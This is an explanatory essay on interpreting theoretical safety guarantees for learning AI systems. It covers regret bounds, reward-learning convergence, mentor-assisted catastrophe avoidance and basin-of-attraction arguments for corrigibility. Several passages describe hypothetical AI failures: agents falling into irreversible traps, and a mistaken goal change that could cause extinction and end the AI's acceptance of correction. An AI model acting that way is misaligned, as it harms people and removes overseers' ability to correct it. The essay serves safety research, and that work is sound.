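This is true of any such policy, but a developer still has to find one. InferenceGuard, the program the researchers tested, searches among possible continuations, and one version uses a small trained network to predict which will turn out well. InferenceGuard's safety rate was 91.04 per cent with Alpaca-7B and 100 per cent with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through safety training. A response counted as safe if a cost function scored it within the budget, and in the experiments that function was itself a language model. Xiaotong Ji and colleagues report these rates, and their abstract could have said, "InferenceGuard kept 91 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses within a budget based on another model's safety scores."

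### "The regret is low, so the system is safe"

Most regret theorems guarantee only that the average regret per decision approaches zero. If total regret grows as √T, where T is the number of decisions, it can reach 1,000 after a million decisions. If each catastrophe adds one unit of regret, the bound allows 1,000 catastrophes, even though the average regret is only 0.001. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim for total regret that goes to zero.

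A published example is Vanessa Kosoy's reply to Michael Cohen's essay *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019). Kosoy, who applies learning theory to alignment, wrote that "Delegative Reinforcement Learning is safe not just asymptotically". In this method, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, and the evidence for its safety is a regret bound.

This bound is better evidence than most because it also counts losses from traps, which are states the agent can't recover from. But it assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action, as Kosoy explained when asked for details. It also counts only lost reward as harm. With these conditions, the claim is that if the advisor avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally, the agent's expected reward approaches the best achievable as the agent gives more weight to the future.

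### "Reward learning converges"

Zhu and colleagues state in their abstract that the maximum likelihood estimator of the reward converges when "the true reward function is linear". They mention coverage only in connection with policies, but reward estimation needs it too, because more data don't correct errors in directions of the feature space that the comparisons never test.

The phrase "the true reward function" also implies that all raters share one. The paper describes a single labeler who ranks responses "according to her own preference". The 60/40 population discussed earlier violates the assumption of a shared reward function. A complete headline would be "If all raters share one linear reward and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the estimated reward differences converge to the true ones for the kinds of pairs that raters compared."

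Plaut and colleagues state an assumption with a similar role in their introduction but leave it out of their abstract. The abstract concludes that whatever an agent can learn without catastrophic risk, it can also learn with that risk if it can ask a mentor for help. The theorem also needs "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones. Using advice from another situation can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Without some such assumption, the agent could learn nothing about new situations from the mentor's answers.

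### "The theorem proves that such systems will fail"

Readers can mistake a worst-case theorem for a forecast. Plaut and colleagues write in their abstract that "in general", an algorithm that doesn't constantly ask its mentor is "nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe". Mathematicians use "in general" to mean "without further assumptions", but many readers will take it to mean "usually". The body of the paper specifies that the result concerns the worst case.

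The next sentence of the abstract describes an algorithm that avoids the problem. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking for help both go to zero as the run gets longer. So the negative result means that for every algorithm that rarely asks for help, there is some situation in which it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. To forecast a catastrophe, one would also need evidence that the real situation resembles that one, as with the lower bounds on agreement between people and AI systems.

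### "It will converge to our values in the end"

People debating alignment often appeal to convergence without giving a rate. The argument usually concerns value learning, in which an AI starts uncertain about what people want and treats their words and behavior as evidence. Roger Dearnaley (2024) develops this argument in detail in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If full alignment has such a basin, developers only need to get an AI's goals close enough to right on the first attempt.

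For an AI designed as a value learner, the argument resembles a standard result about Bayesian learning. If the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability and the evidence can distinguish it from the others, the learner eventually becomes almost certain of it. Dearnaley adds that a capable AI without this design would adopt value learning by itself if it was already nearly aligned. In his 23-step argument, the AI reasons that people built it for a purpose, with limited knowledge and immature technology, so its goals are probably not quite what they intended. It can't use its current goals to judge a replacement, because by that standard the current goals would always come out best, so it has to investigate what people want.

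Dearnaley names three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals and stay willing after each change. It must care about what people want. And repeated changes must on balance bring it closer to full alignment without taking it out of the basin. The third requirement nearly assumes the conclusion, because a process that keeps making progress and never leaves the basin is almost certain to converge. It is hard to tell whether a real system would meet that requirement.

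Dearnaley concedes that a mistaken change of goals in an AI of human-level ability or above could do irreversible damage, up to human extinction. Such a change could also remove the AI's understanding that it needs further correction, and the correction process would then stop while its goals were still wrong.

Paul Christiano disagrees about where the basin of attraction lies. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he argues that an agent with a distorted version of people's preferences will tend to build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent, which accepts correction, would want its successors to have the overseer's actual preferences, even if its own copy was flawed. Value learning in Dearnaley's sense is supposed to have this property too. But a value learner only corrects errors in its estimate, and may keep a wrong assumption about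 what its evidence means, as a learner does when it fits one reward function to a divided population.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen doubts that corrigibility has a useful basin of attraction. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who must build a cargo ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The builders can find and fix leaks and poor handling this way, but after that they learn nothing more from lake tests and must rely on their understanding of waves and corrosion. AI developers also can train away a visible fault without knowing whether they have removed its cause, which makes their task harder.

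Gillen accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, but considers this route to advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen bases that estimate on imagining flaws that tests would miss, and acknowledges that this could exaggerate the risk. The argument is a good reason not to treat a run of successful repairs as evidence of convergence, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is.

### What a learner may do before it converges

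A learner that behaves terribly for its first trillion decisions and perfectly afterwards still converges to perfect behavior.

Even a learner that improves steadily may be almost certain to make a fatal error eventually. Suppose the probability of a fatal error at decision t is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero as t grows. The chance of getting through the first N decisions without a fatal error is then 1/(N + 1), or 0.1 per cent for N = 999. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, it also goes to zero, but the chance of never making a fatal error is one half.

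A definition of optimality can hide the fact that an agent has fallen into a trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. The definition compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. A trapped agent therefore counts as acting optimally, because no policy could do better from there.

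An agent that must be sure of finding the best policy has to keep trying everything, which makes it especially likely to fall into traps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if such an agent cannot receive near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

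This result doesn't support a forecast about an agent's behavior unless the agent is guaranteed to become optimal. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that it applies to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) points out that an ideal Bayesian agent may stop exploring because it expects to lose too much reward by exploring. It then learns little about the actions it never tries, and may never become optimal, even in the limit.

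Convergence can also be extremely slow. Citing earlier work, Ebtekar and Cohen describe a learner that gives some prior probability to every computable environment. Its confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can approach certainty more slowly than any computable function, so a developer would have no formula for calculating how long to wait.

### From the limit to a finite time

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen asks whether alignment research can aim for a guarantee stronger than asymptotic safety. He imagines an AI that correctly understands what counts as evidence about human values. Some sequence of observations would still convince it that everyone would be better off dead, and there is a tiny but positive probability that cosmic rays would produce exactly that sequence by flipping bits in the computer's memory. So the AI isn't safe for its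 whole lifetime with probability 1. It may still be safe asymptotically, because the frequency of flipped bits settles over time at a low rate that a competent learner could allow for.

Commenters objected that the title doesn't follow, because a system with a lifetime failure probability of 10⁻³⁰ has much more than asymptotic safety, even though it also isn't safe with probability 1. One commenter suggested a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T with a probability that rises with T. The commenter expected such bounds to be possible in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, but probably not in general environments. Cohen had already called extreme cosmic-ray activity "a risk I'm willing to take".

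The commenters are right about the logic, and their reply shows what a useful guarantee should look like. But the bound still relies on the essay's generous assumption that the AI knows how to interpret evidence about human values, and interpreting that evidence is one of the main difficulties in learning from raters. Being nearly optimal by time T also doesn't rule out an irreversible mistake before T, so a second guarantee has to cover the learning period.

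Kosoy's method provides a safety guarantee by having the agent delegate to the advisor unless it is confident that the advisor might take the action the agent is considering. The agent generalizes from earlier observations, so it doesn't need to have seen the advisor in exactly the same state. The more weight it gives to the long term, the more confident it has to be. Kosoy acknowledges that an advisor who never loses anything of long-term value is unrealistic, and describes an extension that allows a small probability of such losses.

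The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also relies on help, as does a later one in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). The later algorithm acts by itself when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. Its total regret goes to zero as the planned run length T grows, not as time passes within a run, so designers have to choose T first and set the algorithm's parameters to suit it.

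If no mentor is available, an agent may be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives abstaining a reward of 0 and acting a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious algorithm's average regret goes to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can do this, because it has no safe way to find out which actions are good.

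Ebtekar and Cohen prove separate results for performance and safety. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L. After a long period of high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. It also follows mentors at random times to learn from them. The probability of starting such a period is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000.

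The safety theorem covers kinds of events that a short computer program can recognize. No such event happens for the first time while the agent is in control, so if the mentors never cause it, neither does the agent. The theorem does not cover disasters that take a long program to recognize.

The performance theorem includes all its constants, so we can calculate when it becomes informative. The average squared shortfall relative to the mentor can't exceed 1, so a bound on it is informative only below 1. With one mentor, L = 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, the bound takes about 75 trillion steps to drop below 1. The agent may learn much faster, but this theorem doesn't show that it does.

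### "It isn't a full guarantee, so it's worthless"

The opposite error is to dismiss a bound because it leaves some risk. A test with 3,000 fresh prompts and no failures is valuable evidence about ordinary errors, even though it can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million uses.

Some bounds have also changed what researchers try to do. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a greedy policy that more data don't fix, which shows that a policy can behave badly for reasons other than too few comparisons. Too few comparisons had been the natural explanation before anyone analyzed coverage. Whatever the value of C, it is useful to check which responses raters compared and to distrust high scores for responses unlike them.

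The same analysis suggests which labels to collect next. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing data cover least. A similar rule later worked far better than choosing comparisons at random in the simulated running task.

Many algorithms for learning by trial and error favor uncertain options, because an unknown option may turn out to be the best. Plaut argues that this strategy is dangerous when errors are irreparable, and that an agent with too little evidence should then prefer not to act. Negative theoretical results can also save effort. A developer who knows that comparisons alone can't show how strongly people feel can collect a different kind of feedback instead of more comparisons.

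### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

- What does the loss or regret measure, and which harms would leave it unchanged?
- Does the bound limit an average, a total over time, or the probability of a single disaster?
- Which distribution do the examples come from, and how does it differ from the one in deployment?
- What does the bound amount to at the actual sample size, with every constant included?
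- Did the developer use the algorithm in the theorem, or only one that resembles it?
- Which assumptions can the developer check without already knowing the true reward?
- What can the system do before the guarantee takes effect, and could anyone undo it?
- If the claim is that something is impossible, what does the hard case look like, and why should the real problem resemble it?
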